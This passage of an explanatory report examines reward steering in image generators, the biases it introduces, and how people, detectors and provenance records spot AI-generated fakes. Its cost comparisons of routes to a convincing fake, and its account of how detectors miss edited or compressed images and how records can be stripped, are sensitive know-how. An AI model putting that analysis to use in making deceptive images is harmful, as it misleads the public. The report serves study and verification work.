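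A sampling-time method could in principle use a realism reward too. By Shen and colleagues' ratings, about one in twelve FLUX.1-dev images already has excellent realism. If the chance were the same for every prompt, someone with a perfect judge of realism could generate eight images and find at least one excellent one about half the time. Real judges are imperfect, and optimization would favor images that they wrongly score as realistic, as it exploits errors in any other reward. Steering also cannot teach the generator anything from new photographs, whereas PortraitGen's training did.

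### Changes to the people in the picture

Optimizing for a reward can also change things in an image that the user never asked to change. Abdel Magid and colleagues at Princeton and Harvard published an audit of this in April 2026. They used ReNO to optimize the starting noise of three fast generators for one reward at a time, and compared each image before and after optimization.

Their first experiment used everyday prompts that named the subject's race and gender, such as a woman holding a cellphone. A classifier sorted the images into four levels of sexual content, and the researchers flagged any image above the lowest level. Optimizing for PickScore increased the share of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The amount of exposed skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. None of the rewards was designed to favour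 sexual content, and the others they tested had smaller effects overall.

The second experiment used prompts that did not mention race or gender, such as "a photo of a doctor". The researchers first searched for starting noises that produced a particular kind of person, such as an Asian woman. They then optimized those noises and classified the person's apparent race and gender by comparing the image with portraits of people who had reported their own. With ImageReward or HPS as the reward, more than 80% of the images that began with Black subjects were classified as White after optimization. Across all non-White subjects, the share was 76% for ImageReward and 89% for HPS. Images that began with White subjects were almost always still classified as White.

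Part of this shift could be the generator returning to its usual output, since the researchers had to search for the unusual starting noises. But when they reversed the objective to lower the reward, subjects kept their apparent race more often, so the reward must account for much of the shift. The classifier is a weaker point because it relied on CLIP, which HPS is also based on, so the two may share some errors.

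Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored existing sets of images that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White faces highest on average, even when the accompanying text was an insult such as "dishonest". When the text was a job title, scores tended to be higher for men in occupations where most workers are men and for women in occupations where most are women.

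Attractiveness has a similar effect, as Mannering and colleagues showed in October 2026. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. To rule out differences in image quality, the researchers looked only at how each person ranked the real faces. People tended to rank faces higher when they found them more attractive. They did this even when asked to judge image quality, though the effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference. The researchers also used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard, in which attractive AI faces finished 124 points above less attractive real photographs. On the usual scale, that means winning about two contests in three.

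The scorers show the same tendency. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 attributes of 100 faces, one at a time, and scored the results. Attractiveness was the attribute most strongly linked to the score in four of the five preference models, including PickScore and HPSv2.1. The link was weaker for ImageReward, whose annotation instructions put less emphasis on personal taste.

Steering can then override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues asked for "a photo of an unattractive face" and ran 20 steps of ReNO with HPSv2.1. On the generator PixArt-α, the average attractiveness of the faces, estimated by a separate network on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The HPSv2.1 score also rose, although it is supposed to reward prompt match as well as quality. Correcting the score can remove much of the bias toward attractive faces. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a correction reduced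 the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 scores from 0.33 to 0.09.

The bias could still help a fake face pass as real. Mannering and colleagues cite an experiment by Makowski and colleagues in which participants briefly saw real faces and judged which were AI-generated. The more attractive a face was, the more likely participants were to think it was real. Steering toward attractive faces might therefore make a portrait more convincing at a glance, even if it looks less like a snapshot. But the experiment used only real faces, so the effect may differ for generated ones, especially when viewers have time to look for flaws.

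## What steering adds to the making of a believable fake

Even if steering does little for realism, it gives people more control over what a picture shows, and several researchers worry about this control in their own methods. Yoon and colleagues end *Ψ-Sampler* with a short statement on misuse, where they note that fine-grained control could also help people who want to mislead. They ask for transparency, content verification and guidelines on appropriate use, but do not say who should provide them or how someone might misuse the method.

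### What researchers say about misuse

*Diffusion Self-Guidance for Controllable Image Generation* (Epstein, Jabri and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that also follows a gradient, but takes the score from inside the generator instead of from a separate program. When the generator generates an image of a burger and an ice cream cone floating in the ocean, its attention layers contain a map of how strongly each part of the image draws on the word "burger". The centre of that map shows roughly where the burger will be, and the map's total strength shows how large it will be. If the centre is 60% of the way across the picture and the user wants it at 30%, the penalty is 0.3, and each guided step adjusts the noisy array to reduce the penalty.

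The method can also average the network's internal features over the burger's region, which gives a rough description of how the burger looks. Users can keep that description fixed while moving the burger, or use one taken from another picture, including a real photograph. Epstein and colleagues transferred the look of a dog and of a teapot into new scenes, using one photograph for each and no training.

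Epstein and colleagues warn that someone could use the same operation to put a public figure into a scene of illegal activity. They therefore generated no images of people, and they recommend watermarks and automatic filters as further safeguards. This means their results don't show how well the method copies a face. A generated dog can look right without being recognisably the same dog, but viewers know a public figure's face well. The copying was less reliable when an object looked unusual for its description, and a particular person's face may well be such a case.

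Other papers give similar warnings about methods further from producing a convincing photograph. Hsu and Balestriero (2026), in *Post-Hoc Guidance for Consistency Models by Joint Flow Distribution Learning*, added an adjustable guidance setting to generators that make a picture in one or two steps. They say that better control over image fidelity increases the risk of deepfakes and automated misinformation, and they urge users to pair such generators with content authentication. Their largest pictures were 64 pixels square, about the size of an icon, and nobody could pass them off as news photographs, so the warning is about where the research could lead.

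In *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé (2026) trained a small network to choose sampling settings, such as the guidance strength, while the generator runs. The network learns to make the results resemble real data, so the method needs no reward model. On a checklist from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, they answered "not applicable" to the question about effects on society. They accept that better generators could help people make deepfakes, but say the concern "applies broadly to all work on generative models".

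The checklist's guidelines, which Bourdrez and colleagues reprint, ask authors to point out any direct path from their work to a harmful use. They give an example on each side of the line:

- Authors who improve the quality of a generative model can legitimately mention that people could use it to make deepfakes for disinformation.
- Authors of a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks need not mention that it could help people train deepfake generators faster.

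Bourdrez and colleagues' method seems closer to the first example, because it improves the pictures themselves. Their answer is also slightly inconsistent, since under the guidelines "not applicable" means that the work has no societal impact. But they are right that readers learn little about a paper from a warning that fits every paper on image generation.

Reward steering is harder to classify because the same code can reward a correct number of blueberries or a likeness to a reference face. Whether it leads to harm therefore depends mostly on the reward someone chooses. An algorithm published with a counting reward still saves work for someone who wants a different reward, but they have to find or write the scoring program.

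Steering mostly makes existing kinds of fakes more convincing, rather than making new kinds possible. But it can also be harmful when it leads a generator to make pictures often that it would otherwise make very rarely.

None of these impact statements cites an actual case of misuse. The concern is based on an argument about what the methods could do, which can be partly checked against their test results.

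### From finer control to a more convincing fake

The argument starts from the idea that a fake persuades people when it matches the event it supposedly shows. Control over details helps the maker achieve that match, and steering might also remove flaws that would reveal that the picture is fake. A program checks the pictures, so the maker can leave the computer running until one passes. Because steering needs no training, anyone with a downloaded generator and suitable hardware can begin at once. If all of this holds, more people can make more convincing fakes with less work.

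There is good evidence that steering improves control, but the improvement is moderate. On the held-out layout test, the average overlap with the requested boxes was 0.47 for Ψ-Sampler and 0.40 for the particle method it builds on. For two boxes of equal size, an overlap of 0.40 corresponds to a sideways shift of about 43% of a box's width, and 0.47 to a shift of about 36%. Some of Yoon and colleagues' examples show a larger difference. Rival methods left out an apple or merged it with a red cup, while Ψ-Sampler drew every object in its place. But these examples were selected, and the average suggests that many results were less accurate.

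Making a fake match a real event usually takes more than placing objects. For a fake protest outside a particular town hall, a layout reward could put the crowd on the left and the police on the right, but if the generator has never learned what the town hall looks like, the maker needs a photograph of it. Many fakes may not need this much detail, though. A picture of smoke above an ordinary office block could mislead people if the caption gives a place and a time, and a plain prompt can produce that picture.

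Lettering is a useful test because photographs of public events often include signs, banners and uniforms. *FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) retrained FLUX.1-dev to imitate about 13,000 pictures from a stronger Google model. It trained a second network to tell the two models' pictures apart, and trained FLUX to fool that network. The UniGenBench scores below compare the version trained by following the second network's gradient with two newer generators that had no such training.

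| Generator | Layout | Lettering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 71.8 | 32.2 | 61.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev after retraining | 83.0 | 52.9 | 73.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 85.5 | 76.1 | 78.8 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 87.3 | 71.6 | 79.0 |

The retraining helped a lot, although some of the training prompts came from the benchmark's own training set, which may have inflated the result. Both newer generators still did better, especially at lettering. Ma and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can refine abilities the generator already has but cannot add ones it never learned. The same should apply to steering, which doesn't change the weights. Someone who wants legible placards would probably gain more by switching to a better generator than by steering an old one.

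The claim that steering removes telltale flaws has weaker support. As described earlier, human raters usually found images less realistic, or no more realistic, after a generator was trained on a preference score. In their test of visual appeal, Yoon and colleagues report that all the methods produced realistic images and that Ψ-Sampler's were the most attractive. The realism therefore came mainly from FLUX. A reward can only remove flaws that the scoring program detects, and the popular programs miss some obvious ones.

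Automatic retries are an advantage, but they do not require steering. A person with a hosted account can generate 20 pictures and look through them in a minute or two, and people are better than current scoring programs at noticing when something looks wrong. At the rate Shen and colleagues found for FLUX.1-dev, 20 attempts would usually include at least one highly realistic image, which is all that someone making a single fake needs. A scoring program becomes much more useful when the maker wants hundreds of different fakes, or when good pictures are so rare that nobody would look through all the failures.

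### What the extra computation buys

Yoon and colleagues allowed 1,000 network evaluations for each layout or counting picture. An unsteered run of the same 25 steps takes 25 evaluations, so a steered picture takes 40 times as many. The true difference in computation is probably larger, because the generator, FLUX-schnell, is a distilled model that can make a picture in far fewer steps. At four steps, the ratio would be 250. Following the reward's gradient also requires backward passes, which aren't included in these counts. The experiments ran on A6000 graphics cards with 48 GB of memory, six times as much as the smallest card that can run Black Forest Labs' latest Klein model.

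Whether steering is worth the extra computation depends on how often plain pictures meet the requirement. If a fraction p of them do, it takes 1/p plain pictures on average to get one that does. If a steered picture takes as much computation as 40 plain ones, and more than one plain picture in 40, or 2.5%, is good enough, then generating plain pictures until one works takes less computation on average, even if steering succeeds every time.

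In the chair and table example, 2% of plain pictures had the right layout, so a success takes 50 plain pictures on average. Perfect steering at β = 4 succeeds 53% of the time, but each steered picture takes 40 times as much computation as a plain one. Each success therefore takes as much computation as 75 plain pictures, and the user would do better to keep generating plain ones. But if only one plain picture in 1,000 had the right layout, perfect steering at β = 10 would succeed 96% of the time, and each success would take as much computation as 42 plain pictures instead of 1,000.

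Steering therefore helps most when a maker needs several unlikely details in one picture, because their probabilities multiply. If three independent details each appear in 10% of unsteered pictures, all three appear together in only 0.1%. This is the strongest argument that finer control matters to a forger, but it depends on a program being able to score all three details and on the sampler coming close to the ideal. Real samplers can fall far short of that ideal on a hard task. Ψ-Sampler, for example, got the count exactly right in 13 of 40 attempts.

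*HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong, 2026) timed several steering methods on FLUX.1-dev, all with HPSv2 as the reward. DyMO, like FreeDoM, follows the reward's gradient. The last column below applies the same calculation to these timings.

| Method | Seconds per image | Cost relative to a plain image | HPSv2, steering reward | Plain success rate above which repetition is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
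| Unsteered | 15 | 1 | 0.3072 | – |
| FreeDoM | 240 | 16 | 0.2970 | 6.3% |
| DyMO | 300 | 20 | 0.3004 | 5.0% |
| Best-of-20 | 300 | 20 | 0.3114 | – |
| Noise trajectory search | 1,100 | 73 | 0.3115 | 1.4% |

On FLUX, the two gradient methods lowered the score they were supposed to raise. Noise trajectory search scored almost the same as best-of-20 but took more than three times as long. Xie and colleagues ran these competing methods to show that their own was better, so the settings may not have suited all of them. The gradient methods did work on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, where DyMO raised the score from 0.250 to 0.294. Even so, the FLUX results suggest that a maker can't apply a published steering method to a strong generator and count on better pictures.

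Some newer methods are much faster. RadAG took about three times as long as plain sampling on FLUX.2-klein-4B and raised its steering reward substantially. At that ratio, steering could be worthwhile when plain sampling meets a requirement no more than about a third of the time. But RadAG's tests covered general preference and aesthetic appeal, so they don't show that it can arrange a scene to match a story. If a method as fast as RadAG could also control layout as well as Ψ-Sampler does, computing time would no longer be much of an obstacle.

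HyperAlign is a useful comparison for the claim that steering gives forgers an advantage because it needs no training. Xie and colleagues trained a separate network that takes the prompt and the half-noisy image and produces a small adapter for the generator to use at each step. HyperAlign scored well above every steering method in the table and took only 20 seconds per picture. Training it for FLUX took 12 H100 GPU hours, about as much time as DyMO would need to make 144 pictures.

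A maker who wanted several hundred pictures with the same reward would therefore save time by training first. Other people could also reuse the trained network, so the person making the fake might not have paid for the training. Skipping the training is more useful to somebody who needs a few pictures that meet an unusual requirement, perhaps within hours of an event.

### Other routes to the same picture

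Someone making a fake has several alternatives to steering, most of them easier. The table lists what each requires, using the prices and hardware figures from earlier sections.

| Route | What the maker supplies | Skill | Hardware and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a hosted generator | A description and perhaps boxes for the layout | Writing a prompt | Any device with a browser; 1.5 cents per picture in the cheapest example |
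| Editing a real photograph | The photograph and a description of the change | About the same | Any device with a browser, or a home computer |
| Using an adapter | A ready-made adapter, or pictures to train one | Installing and running a generator | A graphics card; training takes extra time |
| Repeating a local generator | A prompt and enough patience to sort the results | Installing and running a generator | A gaming card with as little as 8 GB for the smallest current FLUX model |
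| Reward steering | A prompt and a scoring program | Running research code and often changing it | About 13 to 50 GB of memory in the tests described earlier; 3 to 73 times the time or computation of a plain picture |

Editing one part of a real photograph leaves the rest real, including the street, the weather and the bystanders, so the background will match other photographs of the place. Steering cannot easily achieve this, because it would have to construct the whole scene from noise, and its scoring program would need some way to check each detail. Editing also requires no programming, since hosted services already offer it.

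An adapter can supply a face or object that the generator never learned, which steering normally can't do, but this difference has narrowed. Epstein and colleagues used their method, self-guidance, to transfer an object's appearance, and they compare this to DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a generator on pictures of one subject. Self-guidance needed only one picture and no fine-tuning, but it did need access to the generator's internal features. Their experiments used Google's Imagen and typically took 1,024 steps per picture.

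Combining these routes may be more worrying. Steering works on a generator that already has an adapter installed, so the adapter could supply a likeness while the reward controls how the scene is arranged. None of the experiments described here tested that combination on a real person, so its effect on how convincing a fake looks is uncertain. It would also require programming skill and a fairly powerful graphics card. A person with both could already make convincing fakes in easier ways, so the combination would matter mainly for scenes that are hard to get through editing or repeated attempts.

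Retraining the whole generator is the most demanding route. Ma and colleagues warn that their method lowers the computing barrier to "hyper-realistic media", but they used 32 data-centre graphics cards, so it lowers the barrier mainly for groups that already have such equipment. If one of those groups releases the retrained model, however, everyone who downloads it gets the improvement without extra computation per picture. With a steering method, each user has to repeat the extra computation for every picture.

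Hosted services could change this comparison. The company that runs a generator has all the access that steering needs, so it could score several drafts, or steer a single one, and return only the result. Customers would benefit without writing code or owning a graphics card, and might not know that steering had been used. At the price above, 40 plain pictures cost 60 cents, which is a rough guide to what heavy steering might add to the bill. That is expensive for casual use, but not for someone who badly wants one particular picture. However, the company would choose the reward, so customers could not steer toward whatever they liked.

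### Tracing a fake back to its method

It would be hard to tell from a fake whether its maker had used steering, because the unsteered generator could in principle have produced the same picture. A picture with a crowd exactly where the maker wanted it might come from steering, a carefully worded prompt or good luck. Investigators would usually need the maker's files or an admission to know which.

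Even if no case on a list of known incidents has been linked to reward steering, some of the makers might have used it without leaving a trace. Very precise details in a picture are not evidence of steering either, because editing and layout boxes can produce the same precision. Strong steering can leave visible signs, but retraining on the same kinds of reward can leave similar ones.

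## Verification: people, detectors and provenance records

People who come across a suspicious picture want to know whether it is a real photograph, and rarely need to know whether its maker used steering. The simplest check is to look at it closely, but study results vary widely on how well that works.

### Why two studies of human judgement disagree

Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 participants whether pictures of men and women were real or AI-generated. They were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, gave much the same task to 1,664 adults, who were right 85.2% of the time on average.

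| | Pavão | Kim and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 165 | 1,664, aged 20 to 69 |
| Pool of images | 120 | 210 |
| Real images | Web photographs of men and women | Portraits from Flickr |
| Generators | Midjourney v7 | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, as of July 2025 |
| Choice of fakes | Several tries per prompt, with the most realistic kept | No picking described |
| Images per session | 20 | 20, after 4 practice images with answers |
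| Average score | 54% | 85.2% |

The choice of fakes may account for much of the gap. Pavão picked the most realistic results by hand because many of the others looked artificial or stylised. Pavão acknowledges this selection bias but argues that people who share AI portraits also pick their best ones. Kim and Kim had each generator write a prompt from a real portrait, then used that prompt to make an AI version.

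*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) directly measured the effect of hand-picking by comparing images the researchers had selected with new images from the same prompts. In 35 of 39 cases, viewers' accuracy was lower on the hand-picked image than their average on the new ones. Hand-picking lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points for Midjourney, 16.9 for Stable Diffusion and 19.0 for Adobe Firefly. These effects are large but smaller than the 31-point gap between the two studies, so the generators, the practice round and the types of picture probably matter too.

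Images from some recent generators fool people even when nobody has selected the most convincing ones. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, used the kind of photographs people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars and spoiled food. They made one AI version of each photograph with each of six generators and kept every image. The 136 participants were right 64.8% of the time overall. Participants recognised 93% of the fakes from Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 51% of those from Black Forest Labs' Flux-2-Max and 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They also judged 36% of the real photographs to be fake.

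Viewers can have a high average detection rate and still miss the most convincing fakes. Suppose they recognise most of a generator's portraits as fake 90% of the time, but one portrait in ten is harder and they recognise it only 40% of the time. Their average is 85%, about the same as in Kim and Kim's study. Someone who makes 20 portraits has an 88% chance of getting at least one of the harder kind. If they can identify it and post only that one, viewers will catch it 40% of the time.

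This suggests that average accuracy is a poor guide whenever a procedure selects the most convincing output, though none of these studies tested steered images, so this is an inference. The inference applies to careful picking by hand and to best-of-N with a good judge of realism. It applies much less to steering toward an object count or an attractive picture, because those rewards don't reliably select for realism.

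### Age, training and crowds

In Kim and Kim's study, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age on phones and 0.2 on computers. A later analysis of the same data put average accuracy at 88.5% for people in their twenties and 65.9% for people in their sixties. The participants were volunteers who found the test through online communities and social media, so these figures may not match the wider population.

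Training can help people recognise fake images. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested a 30-minute lesson on 32 US government intelligence analysts. An expert showed them common flaws, such as waxy skin, garbled lettering, objects that could not work and inconsistent shadows. Each analyst judged 40 images before the lesson and 40 different ones afterwards. Half the group saw the two sets in the opposite order, so the researchers could separate the effect of training from differences in image difficulty.

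The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%. With so few participants, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points. Accuracy rose by 14 points on real photographs and by about 4 points on AI images, though the smaller rise could have been chance. The gain on real photographs is encouraging because earlier training often made people better at spotting fakes but more suspicious of real pictures.

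The trial was published in June 2026, but the analysts took the lesson in 2024, and the images came from the Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion models of the time. Newer generators may produce fewer of the flaws the analysts learned to spot. The second test followed straight after the lesson, so the trial did not measure how long the benefit lasted.

Groups can pool their judgement, but they can also share a bias. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) studied a Reddit forum where members debate whether pictures and videos are real. The group's verdict was right on 72.3% of 285 posts with a known answer. Members wrongly judged 55 real posts to be AI-generated and missed 24 AI-generated ones, and they mistook real posts for AI more often as the year went on. They tried to trace the item to its source in only 4% of the comments that gave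 reasons.

When people can't tell whether a picture is real by looking at it, they may be able to check whether the event it shows happened. Kamali and colleagues describe a case from December 2025, when somebody posted an AI image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster after a minor earthquake in England. Network Rail halted trains until it had inspected the bridge, and 32 services were delayed.

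### Vision-language models as judges

General-purpose AI models can now beat people at detecting AI-generated portraits under some conditions. In August 2026, Kim, Kim and colleagues compared 19 vision-language models with the participants in Kim and Kim's study (*Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*). The models judged 198 of the same portraits after seeing the same four practice images.

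The best models from June 2026 scored about 87%, roughly the same as adults in their twenties and thirties did. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. The table covers four of the models and the human participants. "Balanced accuracy" is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real photographs accepted, so guessing gives 50%.

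| Judge | Fakes caught | Real photographs flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.1% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 22.7% | 88.6% |
| Adults of all ages | 84.7% | 14.3% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 68.2% | 64.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.2% | 1.5% | 58.3% |

The models differ greatly in how readily they label a portrait as fake. Claude Fable 5 flagged every AI portrait but also more than a fifth of the real ones, while Llama 4 Maverick labeled almost all the portraits as real. People mistook real portraits for fakes about as often as they mistook fakes for real ones.

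When the researchers repeated the test with different practice images, the models changed their answers at least once on about a quarter of the portraits, though some of this was ordinary variation between runs. The portraits and their correct labels had been online since August 2025, so some models may have seen them in training, which would inflate their scores.

### How dedicated detectors work

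Most dedicated detectors are neural networks trained on a large collection of real and AI-generated images. Training adjusts the network until it tends to give AI images high scores and real ones low scores. When a user submits a picture, the detector scores it, often between 0 and 1, and flags it if the score passes a threshold such as 0.5. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real photographs.

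Some detectors look for faint patterns that the generating process leaves in an image's fine detail, which people may not be able to see. Others add a small classifier to a network that has already learned to represent the content of pictures. A third group is vision-language models trained for detection, which output a verdict and a written explanation.

Social media platforms often resize and compress pictures, which can damage the faint patterns that detectors look for, and a new generator may leave different patterns from the ones a detector learned. Tan and colleagues tested three public detectors, all from before 2024, on 1,200 images from newer generators. They caught 0%, 1.2% and 9.2% of these images. All three accepted at least 97.5% of the real photographs, so a user who tested them only on real photographs would think they worked well.

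### Accuracy on fakes that circulated online

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) is a harder and more realistic test. The researchers used news reports, fact-checks and social media posts to find 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online. Reviewers confirmed each one from evidence such as the creator's admission or the original photograph. The researchers added 638 real photographs of similar subjects and tested 24 systems.

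The table compares some of these systems' results with their results on Synthbuster, a standard collection of images from diffusion models. PE-518, B-Free and OmniAID are dedicated image detectors. UniGenDet and FakeVLM are vision-language models built for detection. The last two systems in the table are general-purpose models, which the researchers did not test on Synthbuster.

| System | Balanced accuracy, Synthbuster | Balanced accuracy, circulating images | Circulating fakes caught | Real photographs flagged |
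|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | 99.8% | 60.6% | 22.8% | 1.7% |
| B-Free | 97.0% | 66.6% | 36.3% | 3.1% |
| OmniAID | 91.6% | 62.5% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| UniGenDet | 83.3% | 67.7% | 45.0% | 9.6% |
| FakeVLM | 61.5% | 58.5% | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 69.4% | 40.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 79.2% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

PE-518 was nearly perfect on Synthbuster but missed more than three quarters of the circulating fakes. It averaged 95% across eight other test sets, several of which also came from the internet, so collecting images online doesn't by itself make a test realistic. Yu and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the circulating fakes to a combination of photographic realism, small edits and damage from online sharing.

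All ten dedicated image detectors also became worse at scoring fakes higher than real photographs. Changing the threshold would not solve the problem, because it does not change the scores.

GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate depends heavily on the test. It caught 87% of the AI portraits in Kim and colleagues' study but only 40.5% of the circulating fakes, and even that lower rate depended partly on material surrounding the picture. When Yu and colleagues cropped 126 of the images to remove captions, watermarks and other parts of the post, the model's detection rate on them fell from 62% to 34%. In one case, it identified a fake train scene from a visible watermark but classed the same scene as plausible news footage without it.

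Edited photographs were especially hard to detect. Yu and colleagues found the originals of 20 edited images, and in 17 of these pairs, most systems accepted both versions as real. One pair showed a shopfront before and after someone edited out two parked vehicles to suggest that a fire hazard had been cleared, and no system judged both versions correctly. Editing is also one of the easiest ways to make a fake.

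The collection contains only fakes that somebody exposed and documented, so the results may differ for fakes nobody has noticed. Some models' training data may also include these images, which would inflate their scores.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 images, 100 of which are fake, with a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real photographs. It will flag 90 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real photographs, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms will be correct.

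The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = f · c / [f · c + (1 − f) · a]

Here f is the share of images that are fake, c is the share of fakes the detector catches, and a is the share of real photographs it wrongly flags. Because real photographs far outnumber fakes in this example, cutting a from 5% to 1% would raise the share of flagged images that are fake from 15% to 48%.

At the rates Yu and colleagues measured, Gemini 3.8 Flash would catch 60 of the 100 fakes and flag about 155 real photographs, so 28% of the images it flagged would be fake. PE-518 would catch 23 fakes and flag about 170 real photographs, so 12% of the images it flagged would be fake.

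The same detector is much more useful when there is already reason to suspect an image. If half of the 10,000 images were fake, the detector in the first example would raise 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be correct. A newsroom that tests only doubtful pictures can therefore trust an alarm more than a platform that scans every upload can.

Requiring two detectors to agree could also help. If two detectors with the rates in the first example made their mistakes independently, both would flag 81 fakes and about 25 real photographs, so 77% of the images flagged by both would be fake. But real systems often make the same mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that four vision-language models all missed the same 39% of fakes, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent.

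### What is known about steered images

No known study has tested detectors on reward-steered images, so their accuracy on such images is unknown. The closest evidence comes from *REALIS* (2026), a dataset paper on AI-image detection. *REALIS* scored images from 35 open generators with HPSv3, PickScore and ImageReward, and concluded that these preference scores are not a direct proxy for how hard an image is to detect. Steering toward a higher preference score therefore does not necessarily make a fake harder to detect.

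That comparison was between generators, whereas steering changes what a single generator produces. Steering could plausibly make detection easier or harder. The steered picture still passes through the generator's usual decoder, so any faint patterns the decoder leaves should remain. Strong steering can also add visible faults, such as excessive contrast, which might make detection easier. But it can also produce images unlike those the detector saw in training, which might make detection harder. A generator trained with a detector as its reward is a separate case, because good scores from that detector would then be weak evidence of realism.

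### How a provenance record works

Provenance records avoid the problem of judging appearances. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which draws on earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. Its records are called Content Credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. A photograph might acquire and use its record as follows:

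1. **Capture.** The camera calculates a short digital fingerprint of the image data. It puts this in a record with details such as the device and the time, then signs the record with a secret key.
2. **Editing.** The photographer crops the picture in a program that supports the standard. The program adds the change to the history, calculates a new fingerprint and signs the new record with its own key.
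3. **Checking.** A viewer opens the file in verification software, which recalculates the fingerprint and compares it with the one in the record. The software also checks the signature against a list of trusted certificates, which show who controls each key.

If somebody later edits the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the fingerprint will no longer match. The software can then detect that the file has changed, but not how. AI generators can also attach records identifying their pictures as AI-generated.

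The standard guarantees less than many users might expect. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critical study of the standard, lists only two guarantees: software can detect tampering with the record, and changes to the parts of the file that the fingerprint covers. The standard allows a record to leave some parts of the file out of the fingerprint. Its designers did not intend it to determine whether a picture is authentic, although the study finds that some promotional material has implied that it does more than it was designed to do.

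A valid provenance record cannot show that a picture's message is true. A camera can sign a photograph of a staged event, and someone can post a genuine photograph with a false caption. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), people can also strip a record and attach a false one, a risk that version 2.3 of the standard helps reduce. The viewer therefore needs to check who signed the record as well as whether the signature is valid.

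### What a missing record shows

A missing provenance record currently shows very little about whether an image is real. The photographer may have used an ordinary camera, edited the picture in unsupported software or sent it through an app that removed the record. Someone may also have removed it on purpose.

Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 images are fake, that no fake has a valid camera record, and that 2% of the real photographs do. That leaves 9,702 real photographs without a record, so an image without one has a 100 in 9,802 chance of being fake, or 1.02%, compared with 1% before checking. If 95% of real photographs had surviving records, only 495 would lack one, and the chance would rise to 17%.

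*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) makes the same point about deterrence. A forger will lose little by removing a record until people treat its absence as suspicious, and they cannot reasonably do that until almost all content carries a record. Even at 95% coverage, most pictures without a record in this example would be real. A rule that treated them as fake would harm people with older phones or good reasons to remove identifying data.

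Steered fakes would often have no provenance record, because the person making them is usually running a downloaded model and can choose not to attach one. Provenance records are therefore more useful for supporting the claim that a photograph is real than for exposing a steered image.

### Cameras and phones that sign pictures

Leica released the first consumer camera with Content Credentials, the M11-P, in October 2023. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* now signs still photographs in the C2PA format as they are taken, but doesn't support video as of December 2026. It can also use 3D information to check that the camera photographed a real, three-dimensional subject and not a picture on a screen. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that individual photographers can now buy a licence to share this proof for compatible cameras.

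Apple announced Reference Image in September 2026 with the iPhone 18 Pro. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) explains that the phone signs the pixel data at the sensor. Apple's cloud service then develops the picture and adds an Apple signature. The system is separate from C2PA, so verifying these pictures means trusting Apple and its cloud.

Software developers quickly objected that someone could photograph a fake on a screen. The camera's signature would correctly show what reached the sensor, but viewers might take it as proof that the scene was real. Sony's 3D check addresses this weakness, though no camera can check whether people staged the scene.

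The main benefit may be to people whose real pictures are wrongly called fake. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026), who has campaigned for such tools for more than a decade, welcomes Apple's entry. Gregory and colleagues at the human rights organisation WITNESS began building them partly because people were dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as fake.

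### Whether the record survives uploading

A provenance record helps viewers only if its information reaches them. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) notes that platforms may lose the record when they re-encode an uploaded picture. A platform could still read the record before re-encoding the picture and show a label based on it.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities on 21 September 2026. The researchers used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen contained machine-readable signs of their origin, such as ordinary metadata, a C2PA record or a watermark. The researchers posted the files on four platforms and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours.

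| Platform | Signals it says it uses | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Its owner's AI tools and industry-standard signals | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | Its own AI effects and C2PA | 10 of 17 |
| X | None named | 7 of 17 |
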